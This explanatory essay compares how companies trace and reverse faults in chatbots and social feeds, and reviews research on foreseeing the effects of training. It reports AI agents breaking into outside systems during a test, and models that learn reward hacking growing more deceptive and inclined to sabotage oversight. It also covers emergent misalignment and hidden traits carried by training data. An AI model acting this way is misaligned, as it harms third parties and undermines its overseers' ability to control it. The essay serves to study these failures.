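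Stella Laurenzo published an independent audit of 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had shifted from researching code before changing it towards editing it straight away. According to InfoQ, the symptoms she reported largely matched Anthropic's later explanation, though Anthropic did not verify all her claims. Her audit described the decline far more precisely than individual complaints could, but session files don't record the experiments and changes a company is running on its own servers.

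The instruction to keep answers short was easier to trace. Engineers removed lines from the system prompt one at a time, rerunning a broad set of tests after each removal, until one test showed the 3% drop. They didn't have to retrain anything. Several weeks of testing before the release had missed the problem because the tests were too narrow.

A 2025 investigation of OpenAI's Codex was less conclusive. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how the Codex team responded to reports that the assistant had become worse around the launch of a new model on 15 September. Engineers spent a week proposing possible causes and testing them one by one. They found several small problems, such as slightly worse performance on older hardware, but no "conclusive large issue". They traced one striking symptom, answers that switched to another language mid-sentence, to a single bug in the software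 that restricts the model's choice of tokens. The team reported that this bug affected less than 0.25% of sessions.

The engineers had also missed a slowdown in programs that Codex ran on some users' computers, which did not affect the model's answers. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, johnzfitch, an outside developer, describes tracing it in January 2026 to a change that OpenAI had released on 1 October. The developer could find the cause because the code for that part of Codex is public.

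| Fault | Can a program search for the symptom? | Where the cause lay | What the company established |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, goblins | Yes | Training | One reward signal, after roughly four months or longer |
| GPT-4o, flattery | Not reliably | Training | A probable combination of changes |
| Claude, stray characters | Yes | Servers | One misconfiguration, within 8 days |
| Claude, routing error | No | Servers | One error, fixed after 30 days |
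| Claude, word selection | No | Software that runs the model | Confirmed on one model, never reproduced on another |
| Claude Code, lost reasoning | No | Product code | One bug, after more than a week of searching |
| Codex, switching languages | Yes | Software that runs the model | One bug |
| Codex, general decline | No | Unclear | Several small problems |

Companies found a specific cause for all three faults with searchable symptoms. The two faults they explained least well, GPT-4o's flattery and the general decline of Codex, had no such symptom. Eight cases that companies chose to publish can't establish a rule, but there is good reason to expect this pattern, because engineers who can search for a symptom can check whether it disappears when they remove a suspected cause. It matters less whether a human reader would recognise the fault. Anyone could see that GPT-4o's worst answers were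 flattery, but OpenAI couldn't tell from that which change had caused it.

AI systems may speed up this work. OpenAI used Codex to compare the goblin answers, and Anthropic later gave two Claude models the code changes that had caused the lost reasoning. Opus 4.7 found the bug, but Opus 4.6 did not. But Anthropic already knew which changes to show them, so the task was much easier than the original search.

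### How tracing works in a feed

The operator of a feed can usually test a suspected cause more directly than the operator of a chatbot can. To find out what a high weight for replies does, it can run an A/B test that changes only that weight. Facebook could have tested its fivefold weight for emoji reactions this way without retraining a model.

The operator can test many weights at once. Suppose it assigns each of ten million users, independently and at random, to the old or new value of each of ten weights. About five million users then have each value of any given weight, so the operator can measure all ten effects in a single trial. All 1,024 combinations also occur, with nearly 10,000 users in each, which helps the operator find weights that cause trouble only in combination. To cover every combination of ten training changes, a chatbot maker would have to train 1,024 models.

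Chatbot makers have their own advantage because they can examine a change's effect without involving users. They can put the same question to an old and a new model and compare the answers. A feed's operator can also recalculate how last week's posts would have ranked under different weights, but not how people would have reacted to them. An A/B test would show their reactions, but not changes in mood or opinion that nobody measured.

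A/B tests also work badly when users affect one another. Suppose a platform raises the weight of replies for 1% of its users. Authors will hardly notice, because the other 99% still see posts in the old order. If the platform then raises the weight for everyone, authors who provoke arguments will reach more people and may write more provocative posts. The small test would have measured the effect of reordering existing posts but missed the effect of the new ones. A larger test would understate the harm, because users in both groups would see the new posts. The platform could instead change the weight for whole countries, but it would have only a few to compare, and they differ in many other ways.

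Past effects are even harder to trace. In the experiment on X, people who switched off the algorithm kept following the same accounts. If a change to a ranking weight led users to follow certain accounts two years ago, reversing the change today may have little effect. An operator that saw no difference could wrongly conclude that the weight had never mattered.

The cause may also be in the predictions that the weights multiply, which X now gets from a transformer. If the transformer overestimates how often teenagers will reply to violent videos, X's engineers can learn from testing the reply weight that replies are involved, but not why the estimate is wrong. To find that out, they would have to investigate the transformer's training data, much as OpenAI did with the goblins. That data consists largely of people's reactions to what earlier versions of the feed showed them.

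## What can be reversed, how fast, and what remains

A company that still has an earlier version of its chatbot can restore that version without tracing the fault, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Companies that run feeds have similar shortcuts, and some are faster.

### Tools and times

| System | Means of reversal | Example | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | Edit the system prompt | GPT-4o, flattery | Same day |
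| Chatbot | Roll back to an earlier version | GPT-4o, flattery | About 24 hours |
| Chatbot | Switch off a feature or the whole service | Grok, extremist replies | Same day |
| Chatbot | Retrain | GPT-4o, personality updates | About ten weeks between updates |
| Feed | Change a ranking weight | X | Possibly minutes, once engineers release the change |
| Feed | Correct a faulty recommendation | Instagram, violent videos | About a day after complaints spread |
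| Feed | Switch to chronological order | X, "Following" tab | Immediate |

The figure for retraining is the least certain. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, about one every ten weeks. Work on one update may have overlapped with work on the next, so the interval is only a rough guide to how long each took.

The figure for ranking weights is inferred from X's code. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's reading of the code X published in August 2026, X can store a user's scored posts for 180 seconds and reuse them when the user refreshes the feed. Scores based on an old weight would therefore last about three minutes after engineers deploy a new one. Testing and approving the new weight would take much longer.

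All these options depend on the company running the system on its own servers. Some developers instead publish a model's weights, the internal parameters that training adjusts, so that anyone can download and run the model. These are different from a feed's ranking weights. A developer that later finds a fault can publish a corrected version, but it can't recall the copies or make anyone update them. It also can't edit the system prompt, because whoever runs a copy writes their own.

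Feed companies sometimes publish models too. In May 2026, X released a small pre-trained version of its ranking model as a download of about three gigabytes. X can't recall the downloaded copies, but they don't affect anyone's feed because feeds still come from X's servers.

### Whether X still sets its weights by hand

A platform can change a ranking weight only if it still has weights that people set. By 2026 there was some reason to doubt that X still had such weights. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) reports that Elon Musk had said a "lightweight version of Grok" would replace the recommendation algorithm. When X published code in January, heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm* reported that it was still unclear exactly how the system evaluated content.

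X answered the question on 13 August by publishing the weights themselves. Antipov (2026) listed many of them in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, a Russian article on the release.

| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Follow the author | 4 |
| Reply | 5 |
| Copy the link | 20 |
| Block the author | −31.2 |
| Mark "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 |
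| Report the post | −234 |

X removed hand-designed features that had helped predict what users would do, but it keeps these weights as fixed numbers in a configuration file. The weights apply to the finished predictions, so an engineer can still change them without retraining the transformer.

The weights in the table multiply the chance that a particular viewer will act, not the number of people who have acted. X's developers added a note the next day to clarify this, because some readers had divided 234 by 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. The average chance of a report is more than a thousand times lower than that of a like. If a viewer has a 5% chance of liking a post and a 0.005% chance of reporting it, the chance of a like adds 0.025 points and the chance of a report subtracts about 0.012.

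X also still adds rules by hand. For original posts between people who follow each other, it adds 15 to the reply weight, bringing it to 20, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*. In general, X seems to give replies less importance than it did in the 2023 code. CSMaP reported that a reply was worth 27 retweets then, and it is now worth five reposts. The comparison is rough because a different model now supplies the probabilities.

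In a post in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a user named Mick tracks the weight for "not interested" from August to December 2026. Mick read the releases with Claude's help, and nobody seems to have checked the figures. The weight went from −43.2 to −47.52, then to −52.272, −53.07 and −55.72. The first two steps are exactly 10% each, and the last is 5% after rounding. These round percentages suggest that a person chose them, since a model learning its own values almost certainly would not produce such steps.

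Measured in likes, the penalty for "not interested" fell from 86 to 79, though Mick concluded that it had risen. The weight of a like also rose over those months, from 0.5 to 0.708, so an outsider who follows a single weight can misread the direction of a change.

The public code is also incomplete. X kept private the systems that use Grok to predict whether a post breaks its rules, according to Kumari's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*. Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* reports that Keith Coleman, X's vice-president of product, said outsiders could run the ranker themselves. They could then see how a different weight would reorder a set of posts, but not how users would respond to the new order.

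### Facebook's emoji reactions

A platform can take a long time to change a number that it could change at any time, as Facebook did with the weight its ranking gave to emoji reactions. In 2017 it began to count reactions such as "love", "sad" and "angry" as five likes each. According to Nieman Lab, Facebook reasoned that choosing an emoji takes an extra step, which suggested that the post had made a stronger impression. The company was also worried that people were talking to each other less.

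One employee had warned that the new weight might favour controversial posts, and the company's data scientists later confirmed that angry reactions were linked to misinformation. Nieman Lab dates this confirmation to 2019. *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, dates the research to 2018 and adds that users disliked seeing angry reactions on their own posts. Facebook reduced the weight of the angry reaction and eventually set it to zero.

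Data scientists at Facebook then found that users were getting less misinformation, less "disturbing" content and less "graphic violence". Users were as active as before. The company lost nothing it could measure, judging by the documents that Nieman Lab describes.

The *Washington Post* article that revealed the weights drew criticism for presenting the formula as a reward for anger. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objected to its headline, and the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, pointed out that every emoji reaction had the same fivefold weight. People used "love" 25 to 30 times as often as "angry", so "love" influenced the feed far more overall.

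Angry reactions made up only 3% or 4% of all "love" and "angry" reactions combined, so most posts would have lost very few points when Facebook stopped counting them. This helps explain why activity did not fall. It is also a fair defence of Facebook's intentions, but the average doesn't show what happened to posts that attracted mostly anger.

The change could make two posts swap places, as in this invented example. Post A is a friend's photograph of a new baby, and Post B is a furious complaint about a school closure. The example uses Facebook's 2018 points system, which gave a like one point, an emoji reaction five and a substantial comment 30.

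| Action | Post A: chance | Post A: points | Post B: chance | Post B: points with "angry" at 5 | Post B: points with "angry" at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 20% | 0.20 | 5% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| "Love" | 4% | 0.20 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| "Angry" | 0% | 0 | 10% | 0.50 | 0 |
| Comment | 1% | 0.30 | 1% | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Score | | 0.70 | | 0.85 | 0.35 |

Post B leads when an angry reaction counts for five points and trails when it counts for none. The posts tie at 3.5 points, so cutting the weight from five to four would not change their order.

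Angry people also write comments. If 3% of viewers commented on post B instead of 1%, it would score 0.95 even with no points for angry reactions, and would still rank above the baby post. Setting one weight to zero can leave much of a problem in place if another weight raises the same posts' scores.

### Facebook's defence of its 2018 ranking change

The emoji weight became part of a larger change that Mark Zuckerberg announced in January 2018. Facebook would favour what it called "meaningful social interactions", especially between friends and family. According to KEYT, an American broadcaster, Facebook had tested what happened when people received slightly more likes or comments on their posts, and used the results to predict how many more posts they would write. These predictions helped it set the points for each action. The points therefore partly reflected how well an interaction encouraged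 people to keep posting, which is different from how good it was for them.

*Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (2021), a Wall Street Journal article based on internal documents, reports that Jonah Peretti, BuzzFeed's chief executive, afterwards complained to Facebook that the most divisive material was spreading furthest and that his staff felt pressure to make more of it. Facebook's data scientists wrote that the approach had "unhealthy side effects on important slices of public content, such as politics and news". They blamed in particular the heavy weight given to reshared posts.

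Facebook defended the change in a statement reported in Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*. It said that it had aimed to improve people's experience by encouraging conversations between friends and family, and that research showed such contact was better for well-being. "Is a ranking change the source of the world's divisions? No," a spokesperson said, because some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed.

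The company's own documents support part of this defence. Users found posts from close connections more meaningful, and those posts were more trustworthy. Zuckerberg had predicted that people would spend less time on Facebook, and they did. But the spokesperson denied a much stronger claim than the data scientists had made. A ranking change can make political posts angrier without being the source of the world's divisions. Facebook also had a motive it publicised less. People had been commenting and posting less, and the company feared they would eventually leave.

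### How much of the delay was reluctance

The documents allow a rough division between the time Facebook needed to recognise the problem with reshares and the time it took to act.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2018 | Zuckerberg announces the ranking change |
| August 2018 | Tests show that it has slowed the fall in comments |
| Autumn 2018 | Peretti complains |
| April 2019 | A data scientist proposes limiting posts that spread far beyond their author's friends and followers |
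| Spring 2020 | Facebook reduces the boost for widely reshared posts on civic and health topics |
| April 2020 | An internal memo records that Zuckerberg resists applying this more broadly |
| August 2021 | Facebook announces wider tests that give less weight to comments and shares on political posts |

The proposal came in April 2019, 15 months after the ranking change, and Facebook announced the wider tests 28 months after that. On this count, about one-third of the delay came before anyone had proposed a specific remedy and two-thirds came afterwards.

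The timing is less precise in the emoji case. According to the *Post*, Facebook amplified the harmful posts for about three years. The company spent one or two of those years finding out, depending on whether the confirmation dates from 2018 or 2019, and the rest deciding what to do. In both cases, much of the delay came after its researchers had identified the problem.

Some of the later delay was reasonable, because finding that angry posts contain more misinformation doesn't establish what will happen if they lose points, and testing a remedy takes time. James Barnes, a former employee, told The Wall Street Journal that the platform had become so complex that the company didn't understand how the change might backfire. But according to the memo about Zuckerberg, who was open to a test, the company would not launch the remedy "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact", meaning a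 loss of the interactions it was trying to increase.

Poor visibility probably made this reluctance easier to maintain. Facebook could measure the benefit to its business within seven months, while the harm to political debate appeared mainly in complaints and research memos. A manager considering a change would see a definite loss of comments and a less certain gain for society. Facebook could act when everyone had seen the crisis. After the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, it capped the multiplier for live video at 60, having previously given live video up to 600 times the weight of other posts, according to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*.

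Chatbot makers face similar temptations. Users in OpenAI's A/B test had liked the flattering model, so withdrawing it meant giving up that approval. OpenAI still withdrew it within days, while people were publicly sharing its absurd answers. Anthropic took 34 days to restore Claude Code's original level of reasoning, although users had complained from the start. Those users could not easily prove from one answer that the product had become worse. Delay is more embarrassing for a company when anyone can see the failure in a single answer, and this pressure may be a larger advantage of readable outputs than faster detection.

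The two parts of Facebook's delay have different implications for steering. A company has failed to steer its feed if it doesn't know that the feed rewards outrage, but if it knows and keeps the weight because it wants the comments, it has steered the feed towards a goal that others may object to. Making the harm easier to see would help in the second case only if it also gave someone the means or motive to press for a change.

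### Counting what a fix leaves behind

The total harm from a fault depends on how bad it is each day, how long it lasts and how much remains after the fix:

total harm = h · T + R

Here h is the harm per day, T is the number of days until the fix, and R is the harm that the fix does not undo. Fixing a fault sooner reduces T. It may also reduce R, because people have less time to form habits, but it can't remove R altogether.

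Suppose a feed does one unit of harm a day for three years, and a chatbot does 100 units a day for five days. Before the fix, the feed does 1,095 units of harm and the chatbot does 500. Suppose also that in both cases a tenth of the daily harm continues after the fix and then halves every 180 days. The total harm after the fix is then about 26 times the original daily harm.

| | Feed | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
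| Harm per day | 1 | 100 |
| Days until the fix | 1,095 | 5 |
| Harm before the fix | 1,095 | 500 |
| Harm after the fix | 26 | 2,600 |
| Total | 1,121 | 3,100 |

The chatbot now does more harm in total, and 84% of it comes after the fix. The example is probably unfair to chatbots, since five days would usually leave weaker lasting effects than three years. Even so, once a company can reverse a fault within days, reversing it even faster may matter much less than the harm that remains afterward.

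#### Accounts that users keep following

The experiment on X directly measured such a remainder. Gauthier and colleagues used the accounts that participants followed after seven weeks to work out what their chronological feeds would contain. Among people who had originally used the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithmic one ended up with chronological feeds in which the share of posts by conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher, a 60% rise from roughly 15% to 24%. The true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 15 points.

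If X had switched off its algorithm at that point, these people would therefore not have returned to their old feeds. The researchers did not switch the algorithm on and then off for the same people, so they measured what the feeds would have contained but not whether the shift in opinion would have lasted. Whether any of this counts as harm also depends on one's view of the accounts they followed. A fault that led people to follow fraudsters would have the same kind of lasting effect on their feeds.

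Other experiments suggest that what remains is not permanent. Gauthier and colleagues cite a study in which people who stopped using Facebook in 2018 became less politically polarised, although only switching off its algorithm in 2020 had no such effect. Someone who leaves the platform also stops seeing the accounts they followed. A platform could partly reproduce this by asking users to review the accounts they followed while a faulty ranking was in use, but it could hardly unfollow those accounts for them without causing a new dispute.

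The effects of an old weight can also persist in the ranking system, because X's transformer bases its predictions on each user's history. If the old weight filled someone's feed with arguments and they replied to many, the transformer may keep predicting that they will reply to arguments. Lowering the weight makes those predicted replies count less, but it doesn't erase the history.

Some effects of Facebook's 2018 change occurred outside Facebook. Topix, a news site with local forums, had 53% less traffic in the first half of that year than in the previous six months, and another company bought it in 2019. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from an even mix of positive and negative to 80% negative. Some European parties told Facebook that they had shifted their policy positions. Restoring the old weights would not have brought back lost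 readers or obliged a party to return to its earlier policies.

#### Beliefs and attachments formed with a chatbot

The GPT-4o rollback restored the earlier model but could not undo decisions people had already made on the chatbot's advice. Someone who had left a job because the chatbot called their business plan brilliant would still be out of work. OpenAI's account includes no measurement of users' beliefs after the rollback, so R is unknown. Cheng and colleagues' experiments can't establish how long such effects last, because they measured them immediately afterwards.

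If a user returns with the same business plan, a corrected chatbot can tell them what is wrong with it, an opportunity that a corrected feed lacks. A company that stores conversations could also identify and warn people who received dangerous medical advice, though it would have to search private chats. Neither method reaches a user who has stopped using the chatbot.

Attachment is harder to repair, because the fix may itself be painful. A person who relies on a chatbot for comfort could feel the loss of a warm, flattering version as the loss of a companion. The company might still be right to withdraw that version, but R for this user would include the distress that withdrawal causes.

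Chatbots also keep records that can remain after a rollback. ChatGPT's memory lets it draw on a user's earlier conversations, so a corrected model may still read what the faulty one wrote. Developers also reuse old answers as training examples, much as a ranking model keeps learning from clicks on an older feed. GPT-5.5 kept mentioning goblins after OpenAI had retired the personality associated with them.

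### Acts that no rollback can undo

The harms considered so far depend on people reading something and responding to it. Companies also use language models as agents, which carry out tasks by operating other software. An agent can affect people who have never used the chatbot and have no transcript to share.

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, the AI code-sharing company, during a test. According to OpenAI's incident report of August 2026, the attack took place between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. Its agents had also reached an Australian Medicare portal in June, but OpenAI didn't learn of this until August. In both cases OpenAI found out only after the agents had reached the outside system, and withdrawing a model at that point can prevent a repetition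 but can't undo a break-in.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 of the agents in the Hugging Face case had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. At one minute each, a person would need nearly 1,200 hours to read them, or about seven months of full-time work. Software could check such messages as the agents write them, but somebody would still have to act on its warnings, and would have had about three days to interrupt this attack.

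## Whether the effects of a training change can be foreseen

Withdrawing a model can't undo a break-in, so for failures of that kind the maker has to know before release what a change will do. Before training, it can forecast the effect from the training data, and if the predicted effect is bad, it only has to revise the data. After training, it can test the finished model in private. According to the objection from training changes, neither method is reliable, because training on one subject alters behaviour on others and tests cover only the failures that somebody has thought of.

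### Narrow training with broad effects

The best-known evidence for the objection is a 2025 study in which Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, meaning that they trained the finished model a little further on a small dataset, in this case 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The resulting model also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect known as emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a follow-up study, reports that two control datasets did not produce the effect, one with secure code and one with insecure code framed as educational.

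The educational control is the more informative of the two. Its code was also insecure, so the security holes alone can't explain the malicious answers. The difference seems to be what the code implies about its author, since a programmer who secretly adds a hole to a stranger's software is behaving badly, while a teacher who demonstrates one is not.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found the same effect well beyond code. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and wrote three sets of answers for each field, one correct, one obviously wrong and one subtly wrong. They fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each set, then asked each copy 44 unrelated questions. An answer counted as misaligned only if it showed an intention to harm or control people, or promoted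 illegal or unethical acts.

Training on any of the sets of wrong answers produced misaligned models, and training on the correct sets did not. One model, trained on bad advice about car maintenance, suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Subtly wrong answers, which are harder to spot when checking training data by eye, had a slightly stronger effect than absurd ones.

A model can become misaligned even without being trained on wrong answers. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned a model on answers that expressed unpopular tastes in art, music and literature, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. The model became misaligned to some extent, while a control model trained on popular tastes did not.

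### When cheating in training spreads

No company would deliberately train a chatbot on bad advice, but a company may accidentally reward cheating. In reward hacking, a model earns a high score without doing the task properly, for example by making a program pass its tests without fixing the fault. In a study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, published by Anthropic in late 2025, a model that learned reward hacking also began to misbehave in other ways. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) cites this study as having observed the spread of misalignment "in the wild".

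*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes an independent replication in a simple, publicly available training environment. Models that learned to cheat there became more misaligned on other tests, on average across four or five training runs. The increase was smaller when the researchers made the environment harder to cheat in, so the cheating probably caused it.

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found milder effects in a model that had learned to cheat on real programming tasks. It gave no misaligned answers to their 44 questions, but it had become more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight. A company that used only those questions would have missed these changes.

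The training method also matters. When the same researchers used reinforcement learning to reward wrong answers, the effect was stronger in a model without earlier safety training than in one that had it. With supervised fine-tuning, earlier safety training made no meaningful difference. Someone who knows only what is in the training data may therefore predict the result incorrectly.

### What a reader of the training data would miss

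Someone who read Betley and colleagues' dataset would at least have noticed the insecure code, but in subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, the training data shows no visible sign of what the model will learn from it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises the set-up. The researchers tell one model, the teacher, that it is obsessed with cats, and have it continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They then fine-tune a second model, the student, on the numbers alone. The student sometimes answers "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" when asked about its favourite animal.

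Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, tested whether screening could catch such data. They built four datasets that would make a model favour pandas, New York City, Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom, and had people and language models filter out any example that seemed related to the target. Neither a keyword search nor GPT-4o predicted any effect from the filtered data. The model Qwen3-14B named Reagan as its favourite leader in 9.4% of answers before fine-tuning on the Reagan data and in 98.4% afterwards.

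It is uncertain how much this should worry a large company. The title of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs less computing power because it trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. Wang, Xu and colleagues also used LoRA for their preference experiments, so their results don't show whether the effect occurs without it. If the title is right, hidden traits of this kind are less of a risk for a company that updates all of a model's parameters.

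Companies assemble post-training data for commercial chatbots from many separate collections, each meant to teach one skill. If the questions in a programming collection happen to be unusually formal, the model may learn to answer formal questions with code. Murray and colleagues believe such accidental patterns explain some strange behaviour in commercial models. When asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. Claude Opus 4.5 treated a message about a child locked in a room as a riddle about a donkey.

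Every example in such a collection can be a good answer to a reasonable question. The fault is a correlation across thousands of examples, so finding it requires comparing whole collections, just as finding a feed's effect requires comparing groups of users. A chatbot's failure can be obvious in a single answer even though its cause is statistical.

It may still be possible to find the cause. Murray and colleagues also studied Tülu 3, a model whose developers published all its training data, and traced many odd behaviours to identifiable, often simple patterns in that data. They worked backwards from failures they had already seen. Someone checking the data before training could have warned of these failures, but only if they had thought to look for those patterns.

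### Clues inside the model

Researchers can also look at how a model represents its training data internally. OpenAI's team used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into features that each ideally correspond to something a person can recognise. From 2.1 million features, they selected 1,000 that had become more active in misaligned models, adjusted them one at a time, and found ten that strongly controlled misalignment.

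The most powerful feature, named the "toxic persona", responds to text such as quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it in the misaligned models made them behave better. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four models whose parameters are public, and could produce misaligned answers up to 62% of the time by strengthening one of them. They linked these features to web documents about villains and domination.

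A possible explanation for these findings is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from the text it first trains on. Making the model more like a malicious character is one way to make bad advice more likely, so training on bad advice would strengthen that character, and the model would then also answer questions about money or politics as that character would. This fits the educational control, since a teacher who shows students insecure code doesn't have to be malicious.

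The toxic persona feature can also give early warning. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI mixed good and bad examples in different proportions. Their tests found misaligned answers when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The feature had already become more active at 5%, when they still found none. The company would get this warning before release but only after training. The researchers acknowledge that their task was fairly easy, because they knew which misbehaviour to look for and it was simple to provoke.

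Anthropic's persona vectors, also from 2025, are meant to warn developers earlier. Each vector is a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to a trait such as sycophancy. If a set of training examples would push the model in that direction, the developer can flag the set before training on it.

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, tried a related approach on Dolci, a widely used public preference dataset. Each entry contains a prompt, a response that the model should learn to prefer and a rejected one. They measured which internal features were more active in the preferred responses than in the rejected ones, and predicted that training would strengthen those features. They then trained a model on the data and compared its answers from before and after training.

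The predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in how much different features changed across the whole dataset, and 58% for changes confined to particular kinds of prompt. Bhalla and colleagues also used the method to find that Dolci contained many examples that rewarded compliance with unsafe requests, and the trained model did become less safe. This is better evidence for foresight than most experiments provide, because nobody had planted the fault. However, they measured the changes in features on prompts from Dolci itself, so their figures show how well they could predict what the model would learn from the data, but not how far that learning would generalize to unfamiliar situations.

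### Training instructions that limit the spread

A developer may be able to keep what a model learns in training from affecting its behaviour in other situations, without predicting which situations those would be. Tan and colleagues did this by adding an instruction during training that asks for the unwanted behaviour, and removing the instruction afterwards. They call the method inoculation prompting.

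In the simplest test, every training answer was in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training examples included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model learned to use capitals but kept answering in English. The instruction already accounted for the Spanish, so training did less to make it a general habit.

The same method worked against emergent misalignment. The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced it in models trained on insecure code, reward hacking or unpopular tastes, though the models still learned the narrow behaviour, such as writing insecure code. A similar instruction that didn't mention any fault in the code did not protect against it, so the meaning of the words mattered. The researchers think the educational framing in Betley and colleagues' control worked in much the same way.

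*Shallow Beliefs* confirms that inoculation prompting also reduces the spread of misalignment from reward hacking in reinforcement learning. It also tests another way to do this, which is to first train the model on invented documents designed to give it a protective belief. Tests suggested that the model had absorbed the belief, but its misalignment still increased when it learned to cheat, and the documents made it somewhat more misaligned at the start. The objection would lead us to expect this kind of result, in which an apparently sensible fix fails in a way that its own tests don't reveal.

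A developer can write a specific inoculation instruction only if they know which behaviour to name, although the general instruction about malice worked on three quite different datasets. Tan and colleagues also found that prompts such as "You write insecure code" could still bring out broad misalignment in the inoculated models. Someone testing such a model with ordinary questions might miss this misalignment.

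### Forecasts made before training

By 2026 researchers had begun to measure how well they could predict these effects. Wang, Xu and colleagues averaged the internal activity that a dataset produces in a model not yet trained on it, then added this average to the model's activity while it answered test questions. The table compares the resulting forecasts for Qwen3-14B with what happened after training.

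| Favourite named by the model | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

Two forecasts were close. The one for Reagan had the right direction but was far too low, and the one for New York was wrong altogether. The researchers also tried several strengths for the added activity and reported the one that gave the best result. A company making a real forecast wouldn't know which strength to choose.

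In a separate safety test, training on secure code raised the model's rate of unsafe answers from 40.75% to 47.85%, slightly more than training on insecure code did. Betley and colleagues found a clear difference between the effects of secure and insecure code, but they used different models and tests.

Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, ran a much larger trial. They fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and checked for 16 kinds of failure, including sycophancy and deception. Before fine-tuning, a forecasting system estimated the probability that a given dataset would make a given failure noticeably more common in a given model. To make the test realistic, they judged the forecasts on the five most capable models and on datasets the system had not encountered.

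Leading language models did badly when simply asked for a forecast. Given one case in which the failure appeared and one in which it didn't, they assigned the higher probability to the right case between 48% and 65% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers' own system was right 80% of the time. It used a language model to rate how strongly and how broadly the training data encouraged misbehaviour, then combined the ratings with how common the failure was in general and how prone the model being trained already was to it.

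Chen and colleagues' system is less useful in practice than its score of 80% suggests. When they turned its probabilities into yes-or-no answers, it was right 69.7% of the time on a test with equal numbers of both outcomes. Suppose it is equally accurate for both outcomes, and a company uses it to check 100 combinations of dataset and failure. Suppose also that the failure will occur in 22 of them, the same share as in the test data.

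| | Will go wrong | Will not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System gives a warning | 15 | 24 | 39 |
| System gives no warning | 7 | 54 | 61 |

Fewer than half of the warnings would be correct, and the system would miss about a third of the failures. But a combination that drew no warning would have an 11% chance of going wrong, half the original 22%. The warnings could help a company decide which datasets to examine first, but they would not be a good reason to skip testing the finished model.

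Chen and colleagues measured failures with multiple-choice questions. They used the system's ratings to remove suspicious examples from a real dataset, and in most cases the resulting models did better on those questions. In open-ended conversations, the benefit was too small to distinguish from chance. The system can forecast only failures that someone has named, so it doesn't yet address the objection's point about failures nobody has thought of.

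### How far a known fault will spread

It is easier to predict how far a fault will spread once a model has learned it. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models to give unsafe or sycophantic answers on one subject, such as medicine, and measured how often they did so on others. The two rates followed a regular relationship:

z(other subject) = α + β · z(trained subject)

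Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% becomes about 2. The slope β is how quickly the fault increases elsewhere as the model learns it, and α sets the starting level. For each pair of subjects, nearly the same line fitted models of different sizes and from different developers.

The slope can depend on which part of the model the developer trains. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and training only three late layers usually gave a lower slope for unsafe answers than training three early ones. For the spread from medical advice to do-it-yourself advice, the slope was 0.37 with the late layers and 0.63 with the early ones. The table uses these two slopes and an invented α of −1.

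| Unsafe medical answers | Unsafe do-it-yourself answers, early layers trained | Unsafe do-it-yourself answers, late layers trained |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16% | 16% |
| 84% | 35% | 26% |
| 98% | 62% | 41% |

Sycophancy spread almost completely from one subject to others, whichever layers the researchers had trained. A model that flattered users in half of its legal answers also flattered them in about half of its answers about finance or sport. The researchers' predictions for a model left out of their calculations typically accounted for 94% of the variation in sycophancy, but only 67% of the variation in unsafe answers.

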